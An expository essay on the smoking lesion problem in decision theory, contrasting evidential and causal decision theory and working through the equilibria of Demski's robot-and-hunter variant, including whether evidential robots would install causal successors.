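# Self-modification in the smoking lesion problem: do evidential agents turn themselves into causal ones?

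## What is the smoking lesion problem, and how do the two decision theories answer it?

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among options when it is unsure of their outcomes. In the thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but smokers still get lung cancer more often than other people because some people have a lesion that both makes them love smoking and gives them cancer. Someone who knows all this but cannot find out whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke.

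Philosophers use the story to contrast two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by the expected utility of the world given that the agent performs it. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by its expected effects, and holds fixed the probability of whatever the act cannot influence. In the usual version, an evidential agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while a causal agent smokes because smoking doesn't affect whether she has it. Few people agree with refraining, so the story serves as an argument against EDT.

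An agent that can rewrite its own program can also choose which of the two theories to follow from now on. Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, reformulated the problem with robots that cannot see their own preferences, and readers of the post argued over whether evidential robots would turn themselves into causal ones. That argument arose from problems with the original story.

### Origins

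The dispute between the theories began with a different puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars or nothing in the closed box, and she put the million there only if she foresaw that the agent would leave the thousand behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a conflict between two respectable principles in this problem. Taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more whatever the predictor did, but taking one box has the higher expected utility if the agent uses conditional probabilities.

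Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in May 1972, proposed that an agent should weigh outcomes by the probability that they would come about if she acted, rather than their probability given that she acts. When an act is only a sign of something good, he wrote, "only an ostrich" would treat that as a reason to perform it. The letter also contains an early case similar to the smoking lesion problem. A man deciding whether to smoke gives equal credence to two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer. One is that smoking causes cancer in some cases, and the other is that a genetic disposition to cancer goes along with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Stalnaker added that the man cannot independently find out whether he has that temperament, which turned out to be important.

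Gibbard and Harper (1978) worked out causal decision theory in print in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, separating an act's news value from its efficacy. Brian Skyrms published his own causal theory in 1980, and David Lewis published another in 1981. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits Skyrms with the smoking lesion problem. The standard evidential account is Richard Jeffrey's, from 1965.

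### The formulas, and a case in numbers

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts Jeffrey's and Lewis's rules side by side. In slightly simplified notation, with A for an act, S for a possible state of the world and u for utility, they are:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(S & A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(S & A)

Both theories evaluate an act by averaging how well it would turn out in each state. The evidential agent weights each state by its probability given the act, and the causal agent by its unconditional probability. For the causal rule to work, the states must be what Lewis called dependency hypotheses, which are full statements of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. In the smoking lesion problem, two states are enough, one in which she has the lesion and one in which she does not.

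Yudkowsky and Soares supply payoffs. People with the lesion get fatal cancer 99% of the time and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, with dollars standing in for utility. That gives these expected values:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 11,000 | 991,000 |
| Refrain | 10,000 | 990,000 |

Suppose also that half the population smokes, and that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. The evidential agent calculates an expected value of 0.9 × 11,000 + 0.1 × 991,000 = 109,000 for smoking and 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 990,000 = 892,000 for refraining, so she refrains. The causal agent puts the probability of the lesion at one half whether or not she smokes. She therefore smokes, because her expected value is 501,000 for smoking and 500,000 for refraining.

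The example doesn't need a figure as high as 90%. With these payoffs, the evidential agent refrains once the lesion is about a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among non-smokers. The causal agent prefers smoking by 1,000 however strong the correlation is, because she doesn't use it in her calculation.

Demski explains why defenders of CDT like this case. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with a million, so they can ask the causal theorist, "Why Ain'cha Rich?" Evidential agents can't make this objection in the smoking lesion problem. Smokers do die more often, but following CDT doesn't give anyone the lesion. As long as the lesion doesn't influence which theory a person adopts, causal agents have it as often as evidential agents do, and they also get the pleasure of smoking.

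### Is the story coherent?

Demski nevertheless thinks the story is a poor argument for CDT because it is ill-posed. It requires people with the lesion to smoke more than others. But if people follow EDT, and EDT advises against smoking, then nobody smokes, whether or not they have the lesion, and the correlation that was supposed to deter them does not exist. The probability of the lesion given smoking is also undefined. It is the share of people who both smoke and have the lesion, divided by the share who smoke, and when nobody smokes both shares are zero.

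The same difficulty appears in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026), which draws the problem as a causal diagram and adds two variables, the theory an agent follows and the agent's model of the world. Together, these determine what an evidential or causal agent does. Sjölander assumes that the lesion changes neither, so it cannot influence such an agent's choice. It can therefore affect smoking only if some people in the population choose in another way. The framework also allows the lesion to change an agent's theory or model, but such a lesion would be stranger than the one in the story.

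The statistics could come from ordinary people, who smoke on impulse. But an agent who has just worked through the evidential formula knows something about herself that sets her apart from them, and EDT requires her to use everything she knows, so the statistics may be weaker evidence about her. Alternatively, the lesion might occasionally take control, so that a few people smoke against their own calculations and cannot tell this from choosing. That would restore the correlation, but the smokers who produce it would not have chosen by EDT.

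The story lacks a fit between what agents believe and what they do. Game theorists call such a fit an equilibrium. For example, if two drivers meet on a narrow road and both keep right, neither gains by swerving alone. In the smoking lesion problem, an equilibrium is a pattern of choices in which each type of agent does what it ranks highest, given the beliefs that the pattern produces.

The test is easy to run on a population of evidential agents who all enjoy smoking equally. Suppose each agent does the opposite of what she decided one time in a thousand, whether or not she has the lesion, so that there are always a few smokers and a few abstainers to learn from. If everyone means to refrain, the only smokers are people who slipped, and they have the lesion as often as anybody else. Smoking is then no longer evidence of the lesion, and its evidential value becomes 501,000, against 500,000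 for abstaining. Every agent would now rather smoke, so universal abstinence is unstable. If everyone means to smoke, the only abstainers are people who slipped, so abstaining is no longer evidence of lacking the lesion, and smoking stays 1,000 ahead. Universal smoking is therefore stable, and the evidential agents do what causal agents would do.

The two theories really disagree in this problem only if the lesion still influences the choices of people who follow EDT. The obvious way is by affecting how much they want to smoke.

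### The tickle defence

Suppose, then, that the lesion makes its bearers crave cigarettes and that people without the craving get nothing from smoking. People with the lesion will smoke more often even if everyone reasons perfectly. But a person with a craving can usually tell. Say that 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, and that an evidential agent notices the craving in herself. Among people who share her craving, those who smoke and those who refrain have the lesion equally often, so her probability of having it is 0.9 whether she smokes or not. By the evidential formula, smoking comes to 109,000 and refraining to 108,000, so she smokes. The causal formula gives the same margin of 1,000.

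This is the tickle defence of EDT. Khan traces the name to an example in which an agent feels a tickle in his little finger exactly when the predictor has filled the box. Once he has felt it, his choice gives him no further evidence about the money. Ellery Eells developed the defence in the early 1980s, replacing the tickle with a proposition that describes all of the agent's beliefs and desires. If T is that proposition, A the act and S the state of the world, the claim is that P(S | A & T) = P(S | T). The craving is said to screen off the act from the lesion. Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion by considering deliberation. He proposed that an agent should choose the act she expects to prefer once she has made up her mind, a requirement known as ratifiability.

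The defence requires that the lesion influence the choice only through the agent's desires and beliefs, and that the agent know what these are. *smoking lesion as a counterexample to cdt*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, makes both assumptions about a smoker called Susan and concludes that EDT gets her case right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis objected in 1981 that some agents lack this self-knowledge, and that a theory of rational choice ought to cover them too. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know her desires and still doubt that she chooses by maximizing expected utility, in which case she can still learn something from her choice. Jordan Howard Sobel complained that even where the defence makes EDT give the right answer, EDT gives it for the wrong reason.

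Much of this disagreement depends on what one assumes about the agent. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines Newcomb's problem so that nothing the participant knows, including her own leanings, can change the probability that the predictor is right given her choice. The tickle defence cannot work under that condition. Stalnaker's nervous smoker was in a similar position because he could not tell whether he was nervous. Demski's robots are the extreme case, since their preferences drive their choices but are hidden from their beliefs.

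### Choosing a successor

An agent whose choices come from a program may be able to replace that program with a successor, which then makes the agent's later choices. Choosing a successor is called self-modification. People do something similar on a smaller scale when they bind themselves in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments. The first would make her take only one box in Newcomb's problem, and would take effect before the predictor decides. She accepts because the commitment will cause the predictor to fill the box. The second would forbid her to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. She declines because it would cost her $1,000 and would not affect the lesion.

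An evidential agent faces the reverse choice, whether to install a causal successor. Installing one is an act like any other, so she values it with the formula she would use for smoking. She compares how well she expects things to go given that she installs the successor with how well she expects them to go given that she stays as she is.

The usual arguments for CDT do not appeal to an evidentialist's own standards. Stalnaker's jibe about the ostrich has force only for someone who already thinks that causes are what count. A theorem of Sjölander's is more careful but has the same limit. He considers a policy-maker who could impose a decision theory on a whole population, and proves that CDT would do at least as well as EDT if the agents' models are correct and the theory affects their welfare only through their acts. But this compares the causal effects of imposing each theory, and a convinced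 evidentialist can reject that standard. She could not so easily dismiss a calculation that used her own formula and favoured a causal successor.

Demski hoped there might be such an argument, one "persuasive to an EDT agent". He was drawing on an idea he thought he had read in an academic paper but could not trace. On this idea, EDT and CDT agree for an ideal agent who can take account of every input to her own decision. An agent who cannot see some of those inputs goes wrong by following EDT, and CDT corrects the error by cutting the links that the missing knowledge would have screened off. If that is right, an evidential agent who knows that her self-knowledge is incomplete may have a reason to let a causal agent make her decisions.

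## How do robots behave when they cannot see their own preferences?

To test his idea, Demski needed agents whose choices depend on something they cannot take into account. The woman in the original story doesn't qualify, because she can notice any craving that influences her choice.

In *CDT=EDT?*, Demski recalls that in mid-2017 he began to examine his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causality, and found grounds to reject every argument that had seemed to favour CDT. That same year, he introduced the robots in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, where he tried to build the strongest argument for CDT.

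### Two modules

Each robot has an epistemic module and a decision module. The epistemic module holds the robot's beliefs, which are probabilities and, in a causal robot, also beliefs about what causes what. The decision module uses these beliefs and the robot's utility function to compute a value for each act by the evidential or the causal formula. The robot then performs the act with the highest value.

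The robot uses its utility function in every calculation but does not know what that function is, and it cannot read its own source code. Demski also rules out introspection of any kind, so the epistemic module receives no information about what happens inside the decision module. With introspection, a robot might notice that smoking had scored well and infer that it likes smoking, which would bring back the tickle defence. The robot can therefore learn about its preferences only from its own actions.

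In a later post, *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski explains why the example needs a blind spot like this. Causal and evidential decision theory can disagree only when the agent has not observed some cause of its own choice, and for the robots that cause is the utility function.

He admitted that this is "simply a bad agent design", but thought it a realistic extrapolation from the AI systems of the time and a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. He would have preferred an example without an obvious design flaw, but he didn't have one. He also acknowledged that his conclusions might depend on this kind of ignorance. In that case, the remedy might be to build agents that know their utility functions rather than to adopt CDT.

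One reader of the post tried to design a better agent. This agent can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, and it starts with even odds. It can first run a computation, which subtracts 10 from its payoff and moves the probability of success to either 99% or 1%. Computing first has an expected value of 34.5, while attempting the mission without computing has an expected value of −450. The reader argued that an evidential agent would still be tempted to skip the computation. If agents normally attempt the mission only after computing good odds, an attempt is a sign of good odds, and the evidential value of attempting it seems to be 89.

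Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't run the computation. Agents that attempt the mission without computing succeed only half the time, so an evidential agent computes first, as a causal agent does. The reader gave up the example, except as a guide to "approximately how badly designed an agent needs to be" before the theories diverge. It is hard to make EDT go wrong by hiding a fact that plays no part in the agent's choice, but the robots' decision module does use their utility functions.

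### The hunter

Half the robots are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at +10. The rest are non-smoke-lovers, which value it at −1 because they don't enjoy it and have to pay for something to smoke. Both types value their own destruction at −100.

A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers. He destroys every robot on the list, whether or not it smokes, and no others. The robots cannot remove or hide their serial numbers, and they cannot see the list, so a robot learns nothing from its own number. They know everything else about the situation, including what the hunter does.

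| | Hunter destroys the robot | Hunter spares the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover doesn't smoke | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-smoke-lover doesn't smoke | −100 | 0 |

The hunter replaces the cancer, and the love of smoking replaces the lesion. This fixes the original story because a robot's love of smoking enters directly into its calculation, so the two types of robot can behave differently even though they follow the same decision theory and hold the same beliefs.

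Half of the entries in the table describe outcomes that never happen, because the hunter destroys all smoke-lovers and no other robots. A robot that doesn't know its type still needs these entries, because it has to consider both being destroyed and being spared. When a smoke-lover considers smoking, it assigns +10 to the world in which it survives, even though in that world it would be a non-smoke-lover and smoking would be worth −1 to it. It does this because its decision module applies a single utility function to every outcome.

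This rule can be called own-utility valuation. One reader thought it inconsistent, but it is the rule that Demski's robots follow. As a formula, the value of an act to an evidential robot is:

V(act) = u(act) − 100 × P(smoke-lover | act)

Here u(act) is the robot's own payoff from the act itself. It is 10 or −1 for smoking, depending on the robot's type, and 0 for not smoking. The last term is the loss from destruction multiplied by the probability that the robot is a smoke-lover given the act. Both types use the same probability because their epistemic modules have the same information.

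A causal robot uses the unconditional probability of being a smoke-lover, which is one half. A causal smoke-lover therefore values smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and not smoking at −50, so it smokes. A causal non-smoke-lover values smoking at −51 and not smoking at −50, so it doesn't smoke. These values stay the same whatever the other robots do.

### The evidential robots' equilibrium

An evidential robot's calculation depends on the other robots, because how strongly smoking indicates that a robot is a smoke-lover depends on how often each type smokes. Those rates depend in turn on the robots' calculations, so the solution has to be an equilibrium.

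Demski assumes that both types take every option with at least a small probability ε, the exploration rate, which keeps the conditional probabilities defined. Only EDT needs exploration for this purpose, since a causal agent can work out the effects of an act that nobody performs. In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, an evidential agent may take an act with a probability above ε only if no other act has a higher expected utility, conditional on performing it.

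Suppose first that neither type smokes except by exploring. Smokers are then no more likely than abstainers to be smoke-lovers. A smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and not smoking at −50, so it would choose to smoke, which contradicts the assumption.

Now suppose that all the smoke-lovers smoke, apart from rare exploration, and that the non-smoke-lovers don't. Whether a robot smokes is then almost conclusive evidence of whether it is a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover therefore values smoking at about −90 and not smoking at about 0. It would much rather stop, so this pattern isn't stable either.

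The equilibrium must lie somewhere between these two patterns. With an exploration rate of one in a thousand, and with the non-smoke-lovers smoking only at that rate, a smoke-lover's values are:

| Share of smoke-lovers who smoke | P(smoke-lover), given smoking | P(smoke-lover), given not smoking | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | −40.0 | −50.0 |
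| 0.15% | 60.0% | 50.0% | −50.0 | −50.0 |
| 1% | 90.9% | 49.8% | −80.9 | −49.8 |
| 50% | 99.8% | 33.4% | −89.8 | −33.4 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% | −89.9 | −0.1 |

The two acts are equally good when about 0.15% of smoke-lovers smoke, which is 1.5 times the exploration rate. The figure of 1.5 can be found directly. When almost no robots smoke, not smoking is hardly evidence of anything, so it is worth −50. Smoking is also worth −50 when 10 − 100 × P = −50, which gives P = 0.6. If smoke-lovers smoke with probability p and non-smoke-lovers with probability ε, then 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers when p / (p + ε) = 0.6, and so p = 1.5ε. (The exact figure is very slightly lower, because abstainers are then a little less likely than not to be smoke-lovers.)

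With a million robots of each type, this means about 1,500 smoke-lovers and 1,000 non-smoke-lovers smoke. The non-smoke-lovers have no reason to smoke more often, because they value smoking at −1 − 60 = −61 and not smoking at −50.

The table also shows that even a little smoking among the smoke-lovers is enough to put them off. If just 1% of them smoked, nine in ten smokers would be smoke-lovers, because so few other robots smoke. Evidential smoke-lovers can smoke only as long as the non-smoke-lovers' exploration keeps smoking weak evidence of being a smoke-lover. Demski remarks that EDT sometimes gives agents a motive to avoid acts that would reveal their utility functions, and here that motive stops nearly all the smoke-lovers from smoking.

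To explain why robots with no preference between two acts would smoke at exactly the rate that keeps them indifferent, Demski suggests imagining a very small amount of noise in their calculations. Suppose that smoking is slightly worse than not smoking for a smoke-lover, but random errors occasionally make it look better. With an exploration rate of one in a thousand, the errors need to make smoking look better to only about one smoke-lover in 2,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens when the true gap is about 3.3 times their standard deviation, which is tiny if the errors are tiny. The rate also corrects itself. If too few smoke-lovers smoke, smoking becomes weaker evidence and looks better, so more of them smoke. The reverse happens if too many smoke. The non-smoke-lovers are 11 units away from indifference, so small errors don't affect them.

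### Why there is no other equilibrium

Demski describes this equilibrium in words, and it is worth checking that it is the only one. Everything depends on how much more likely a robot is to be a smoke-lover if it smokes than if it doesn't. Call this difference D:

D = P(smoke-lover | smoking) − P(smoke-lover | not smoking)

A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking itself and loses 100 × D because of what smoking indicates, so it prefers to smoke when D is below 0.10. A non-smoke-lover loses 1 from smoking itself, so it prefers to smoke only when D is below −0.01, which requires smoking to be evidence against being a smoke-lover.

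If D were above 0.10, neither type would want to smoke. Both would smoke only at the exploration rate, so D would be zero, a contradiction. If D were between −0.01 and 0.10, the smoke-lovers would smoke as often as they could and the non-smoke-lovers as rarely as they could. D would then be close to 1, another contradiction. If D were −0.01 or lower, the smoke-lovers would again smoke as often as they could. The non-smoke-lovers could at most match them, so smoking could not be evidence against being a smoke-lover, and D could not be negative.

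That leaves D = 0.10, where the non-smoke-lovers smoke only at the exploration rate and the smoke-lovers are indifferent. As the smoke-lovers' smoking rate rises from ε to its maximum, D rises steadily from zero to nearly 1, so it equals 0.10 at just one rate, which is about 1.5ε for small ε.

### Unequal numbers

A reader who did not find Demski's conclusion obvious worked out the game for any share n of smoke-lovers in the population. The answer has two parts:

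For n below 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke with probability kε, where k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²).

For n above 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke with probability p = 10 − 9/n.

Both formulas apply when ε is very small. With equal numbers, the first gives k = 1.5, as above. The reader also ran a short simulation, which agreed with the formulas.

The change at 0.9 occurs because a smoke-lover will accept an increase of up to ten percentage points in its probability of destruction in exchange for smoking. Suppose that half of the robots are smoke-lovers. If many of them smoked, smoking would raise a robot's probability of being a smoke-lover from 50% or less to nearly 100%, which is far too much. They can therefore smoke only about as rarely as the explorers do. But if 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, even certainty of being one is only five points above the starting probability, so many of them can smoke.

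At n = 0.95, the second formula gives a smoking rate of about 0.53 among smoke-lovers. Of every 100 robots, about 50 smoke, and apart from a negligible number of explorers, these are all smoke-lovers. The other 50 are 45 smoke-lovers and 5 non-smoke-lovers, so an abstainer has a 90% chance of being a smoke-lover. Smoking is worth 10 − 100 = −90, and not smoking is worth the same, 0.9 × (−100) = −90. As n approaches 1, nearly all smoke-lovers smoke, because a robot that is already almost certain of its type learns little from its own choice.

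The multiple of ε also becomes large when smoke-lovers are very rare. If they make up 1% of the population, they smoke about 12 times as often as non-smoke-lovers, because that is how much more they must smoke before a smoker's chance of being a smoke-lover reaches 11%, ten points above the 1% starting probability. Even so, with an exploration rate ε of one in a thousand, only about 1.2% of them smoke. Unless smoke-lovers make up about 90% or more of the population, EDT keeps nearly all of them from smoking.

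### What the robots actually get

With equal numbers of smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers, every evidential robot that doesn't smoke values its situation at about −50. The hunter destroys the smoke-lovers, which almost never smoke, so they actually get about −100 each, while the non-smoke-lovers are spared and get about 0. A smoke-lover that smoked would get −90, which is 10 better, because the hunter was going to destroy it anyway.

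Causal smoke-lovers do smoke, so they get −90. The hunter destroys half the robots whichever theory they follow, but the average payoff is about −45 in a causal population and about −50 in an evidential one. In this game, it is the causal smoke-lover who could ask the evidential one, "Why Ain'cha Rich?" Demski concludes that abstaining looks like a mistake by EDT, because smoking does not increase a robot's chance of destruction.

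He also cared about the result because he suspected that problems which seem to require causal reasoning could be solved by an "updateless" agent, one that uses its decision theory to choose a policy as soon as it comes into existence and keeps to it. He had regarded XOR blackmail as the main effective argument against EDT. In that puzzle, paying the blackmailer is evidence of a good outcome but does not help cause it, and an evidential agent pays. But an updateless evidential agent handles the case correctly, so the puzzle gives no reason to prefer CDT once agents choose their policies in advance.

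Choosing early doesn't help the smoking robots in the same way. A robot knows no more about its type when it decides whether to smoke than when it came into existence, so it never had a more ignorant point of view from which smoking would look better. Adopting a policy of smoking is as strong a sign of being a smoke-lover as smoking itself. Demski concluded that this problem seems to require CDT. His reasoning is sound if a policy only settles whether the robot smokes, but a robot that can rewrite itself could also leave that decision to a causal successor.

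## If each robot may choose its successor, do they all switch to causal decision theory?

Demski claimed that choosing a policy at the outset would not help the robots. A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* replied that this depends on what kind of thing a policy is.

Demski's conclusion that the problem requires CDT depended on the answer. If evidential robots would all install causal successors, then an updateless evidential agent would get the problem right after all, by following its own formula. Demski would then have the argument he was hoping for, in which EDT itself recommends CDT.

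### The exchange

The commenter agreed with Demski about policies that are self-sufficient programs. But the commenter claimed that if a program has "oracle access" to the robot's utility function, there is an equilibrium in which smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers all turn themselves into causal agents.

An oracle here is a component that a program can query for an answer the program itself doesn't contain. The utility oracle gives the successor access to the robot's true utility function, which the robot's beliefs do not include. The robot's own decision module already queries that function whenever it ranks two acts, and the successor would keep that access.

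The commenter admitted that the example also has "bad" equilibria, such as one in which the non-smoke-lovers keep EDT and the smoke-lovers switch with some probability. These seemed to result from a "degenerate" feature of the example. Smoke-lovers have a reason to leave EDT, but non-smoke-lovers have none at all, since they don't smoke under either theory.

A respondent objected that the non-smoke-lovers' incentive to switch is negative rather than zero. A non-smoke-lover doesn't know that it is one, so if it builds a causal successor with access to its true utility function, for all it knows the successor will smoke, which it doesn't want. The respondent therefore doubted that universal switching is an equilibrium. They added that a non-smoke-lover would rather write its utility function into the successor by hand, although doing so would be evidence of what that function is.

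The commenter conceded the point and added that the setting was confusing. It became even stranger, the commenter said, if the agent did not commit itself once and for all, because then "it doesn't trust its future-self".

Nobody in the thread worked through the disagreement numerically, but Demski's payoffs are enough to settle it. The calculation is useful because the non-smoke-lovers object to the small loss from smoking a cigarette, while a robot that is destroyed loses 100, and it isn't obvious that so small a loss could stop everyone from switching.

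### Programs that can't look up the type

Leaving chance aside, there are four things a policy could tell a robot to do:

1. Smoke, whichever type it is.
2. Don't smoke, whichever type it is.
3. Smoke only if it is a smoke-lover.
4. Smoke only if it is a non-smoke-lover.

A self-sufficient program contains everything it will ever use. The robot that installs it doesn't know its own type, and the program has no means of finding out, so the program behaves the same way in a smoke-lover as in a non-smoke-lover. That leaves only the first two policies, or a random mixture of them. (A causal program with a utility function written into it is no exception, since it does whatever that function favours in either type of robot.)

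Choosing between the first two policies is the same problem as the smoking game. A robot that installs a program for smoking will smoke, and installing the program is as much a sign of being a smoke-lover as smoking is. To a smoke-lover, installing it is worth 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | installing it). This formula has the same form and solution as the one for smoking, so smoke-lovers install the program at 1.5 times the exploration rate.

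A program that smokes with probability one half doesn't help either. Before counting the evidence, a smoke-lover values this program at only 5, so it will accept only a five-point rise in its probability of destruction, from 50% to 55%. Smoke-lovers would install the program at about 1.2 times the exploration rate. Demski's claim therefore holds for self-sufficient programs.

The oracle successor follows the third policy. It consults the oracle and, being a causal agent, smokes if the answer is +10 and doesn't if the answer is −1.

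The commenter's proposal is attractive because both types of robot can install the same program and still behave differently. If every robot installs it, doing so reveals nothing about the robot. The successor's later smoking does reveal the robot's type, but by then a causal agent is making the choice, and it doesn't treat that evidence as a reason not to smoke.

### What switching is worth

Suppose each robot can either stay evidential or switch by installing an oracle successor. Let x be the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it switches, and y the probability that it is one given that it stays.

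A smoke-lover that considers switching assigns probability x to being a smoke-lover. In that case, its successor smokes and the hunter destroys the robot, for a total of −90. If it is a non-smoke-lover, which has probability 1 − x, the successor doesn't smoke, the hunter leaves the robot alone, and the total is 0. The expected value of switching is therefore −90x.

A non-smoke-lover makes the same forecast but values the outcomes differently. In the world where it is a smoke-lover, it counts a loss of 1 for the successor's cigarette and 100 for being destroyed, so switching is worth −101x to it.

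A robot that stays evidential hardly ever smokes in the smoking game, so only the risk of destruction matters. Staying evidential is therefore worth about −100y to either type of robot.

| | Switch | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90x | −100y |
| Non-smoke-lover | −101x | −100y |

The −101 is strange because no non-smoke-lover will ever receive it, since a non-smoke-lover's oracle successor never smokes. It enters the calculation through own-utility valuation. The non-smoke-lover imagines being a smoke-lover, foresees that its successor would smoke, and counts the smoking as a loss according to its present utility function.

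### Testing the commenter's equilibrium

With equal numbers of the two types, the main candidates come out as follows.

| Pattern | x | y | Smoke-lover: switch, stay | Non-smoke-lover: switch, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone switches | 1/2 | 1/2 | −45, −50 | −50.5, −50 |
| Only smoke-lovers switch | about 1 | about 0 | −90, 0 | −101, 0 |
| Nobody switches, except by exploring | 1/2 | 1/2 | −45, −50 | −50.5, −50 |
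| Smoke-lovers switch at 1.25ε, non-smoke-lovers at ε | 5/9 | about 1/2 | −50, −50 | −56.1, −50 |

When everyone switches, only explorers stay, and they are equally likely to be either type. Smoke-lovers prefer switching by 5 points, but non-smoke-lovers prefer staying by half a point, because they lose one point if their successor smokes, which happens with probability one half. So the respondent was right that universal switching is not an equilibrium. If the non-smoke-lovers had no incentive either way, as the commenter supposed, they would have valued both options at −50, and universal switching would have been an equilibrium.

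If the non-smoke-lovers keep EDT, which does them no harm, the smoke-lovers keep it too, and the commenter's whole result fails. When only smoke-lovers switch, switching is nearly conclusive evidence of being on the hunter's list. A smoke-lover then values switching at −90 and staying at about 0, so it stays with EDT instead of becoming a causal agent and smoking.

Smoke-lovers stop wanting to switch soon after non-smoke-lovers begin to stay. With a million robots of each type, an exploration rate of one in a thousand, and everyone initially choosing to switch, about 1,000 smoke-lovers stay by accident. If about 1,220 non-smoke-lovers stay, 45% of the robots that stay are smoke-lovers and staying is worth −45, so smoke-lovers no longer have a reason to switch. If 10,000 non-smoke-lovers stay, or 1% of them, only one in eleven of the robots that stay is a smoke-lover. Staying is then worth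 about −9 and switching about −45, so no evidential robot of either type wants to switch.

The opposite arrangement, with only the non-smoke-lovers switching, is no better. Switching would then be excellent news, and the smoke-lovers would switch as well.

In the third row of the table, the robots switch only by exploring, and the values are the same as when everyone switches. In both cases the choice carries no information, and the two types disagree about what to do. If they act on their disagreement, the choice becomes informative, and the smoke-lovers no longer want to switch because doing so would give them unfavorable evidence about themselves.

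### The equilibrium

The remaining possibility is a compromise close to the third row. Suppose the non-smoke-lovers switch only at the exploration rate ε. Some smoke-lovers prefer to switch, and as they do, x rises above one half. So few robots switch that staying remains uninformative and is worth about −50. Smoke-lovers stop gaining from switching when −90x = −50, or x = 5/9. The robots that switch then include five smoke-lovers for every four non-smoke-lovers, so the smoke-lovers switch at a rate of 1.25ε.

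The non-smoke-lovers value switching at −101 × 5/9, or about −56.1, and staying at −50, so they have no reason to switch more often. In the population of two million, about 1,250 smoke-lovers and 1,000 non-smoke-lovers install a causal successor, and the rest stay evidential.

Tiny errors in the smoke-lovers' calculations can keep them at this rate, as Demski suggested for smoking. Exploration already accounts for most of the switching, so the errors need to make switching look better to only one smoke-lover in 4,000. This happens when the true gap between the options is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the errors.

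This game has no other equilibrium. Whenever a non-smoke-lover is willing to switch, a smoke-lover strictly prefers to, because switching always looks worse to the non-smoke-lover and staying looks about the same to both. In any equilibrium, smoke-lovers therefore switch at least as often as non-smoke-lovers, so x is at least as large as y. A non-smoke-lover would switch only if x were slightly smaller than y, so it always stays. Given that, if all smoke-lovers switched, each would rather stay, and if all stayed, each would rather switch. They must therefore switch at the only rate that makes them indifferent.

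The commenter listed this pattern among the "bad" equilibria, with smoke-lovers switching "with some probability". With Demski's payoffs, it is the only equilibrium, and smoke-lovers switch with probability close to zero.

### Why 1.25 and not 1.5

Smoke-lovers install an oracle successor at 1.25 times the exploration rate, but smoke directly at 1.5 times that rate. This seems odd at first, since they would install the successor only because it might smoke.

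The explanation is again own-utility valuation. A smoke-lover that smokes counts its 10 even in the world in which it would be a non-smoke-lover, but its oracle successor would not smoke in that world. So the smoke-lover expects to collect the 10 only with probability x, and the two conditions for indifference are different:

Smoking: 10 − 100 × P = −50, so P = 0.6

Switching: 10 × x − 100 × x = −50, so x = 5/9, or about 0.556

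The smoke-lover regards the oracle successor much as it would regard a program that smoked five times in nine. It expects about 5.6 points of enjoyment from the successor, so it will accept a rise of about 5.6 percentage points in its probability of destruction. For a cigarette, which is worth the full 10 points, it would accept a rise of 10 percentage points. Odds of 60 to 40 give a ratio of 1.5, and odds of 5 to 4 give 1.25.

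The smoke-lover therefore values the oracle only for the one-half chance of a cigarette, not for matching its behaviour to its preferences. A successor that followed the fourth policy would smoke only if the robot was a non-smoke-lover. If installing it revealed nothing, a smoke-lover would still value it at 5 − 50 = −45, the same value it gives the successor that gets its preferences right.

The gap between smoking and switching becomes much wider when smoke-lovers are rare. For a share n of smoke-lovers below 0.9, and a very small exploration rate, the same reasoning gives a switching rate of kε, where:

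k = 10(1 − n) / (9 − 10n)

With equal numbers of smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers, this is 1.25. If smoke-lovers make up 1% of the population, it is about 1.11, whereas they would smoke at about 12 times the exploration rate. A smoke-lover in that population is nearly sure that it is a non-smoke-lover. It would enjoy a cigarette just as much, but it expects an oracle successor to smoke only about 1% of the time, so installing one is worth about 0.1 points to it.

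Changing the mix of types doesn't make every robot switch either. If every robot switched, a non-smoke-lover would value switching at −101n and staying at −100n. The difference shrinks as smoke-lovers become rarer, but staying always has the higher value.

### What the robots lose by staying

If every robot switched, their average payoff would be −45, the same as if they had been causal all along. In the equilibrium, the average stays at about −50.

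The option of switching helps a little. The 1,250 smoke-lovers that install a causal successor all smoke, as do about 1,500 of those that stay evidential, which raises the number of smokers from about 1,500 to about 2,750. That is still fewer than three in every thousand smoke-lovers.

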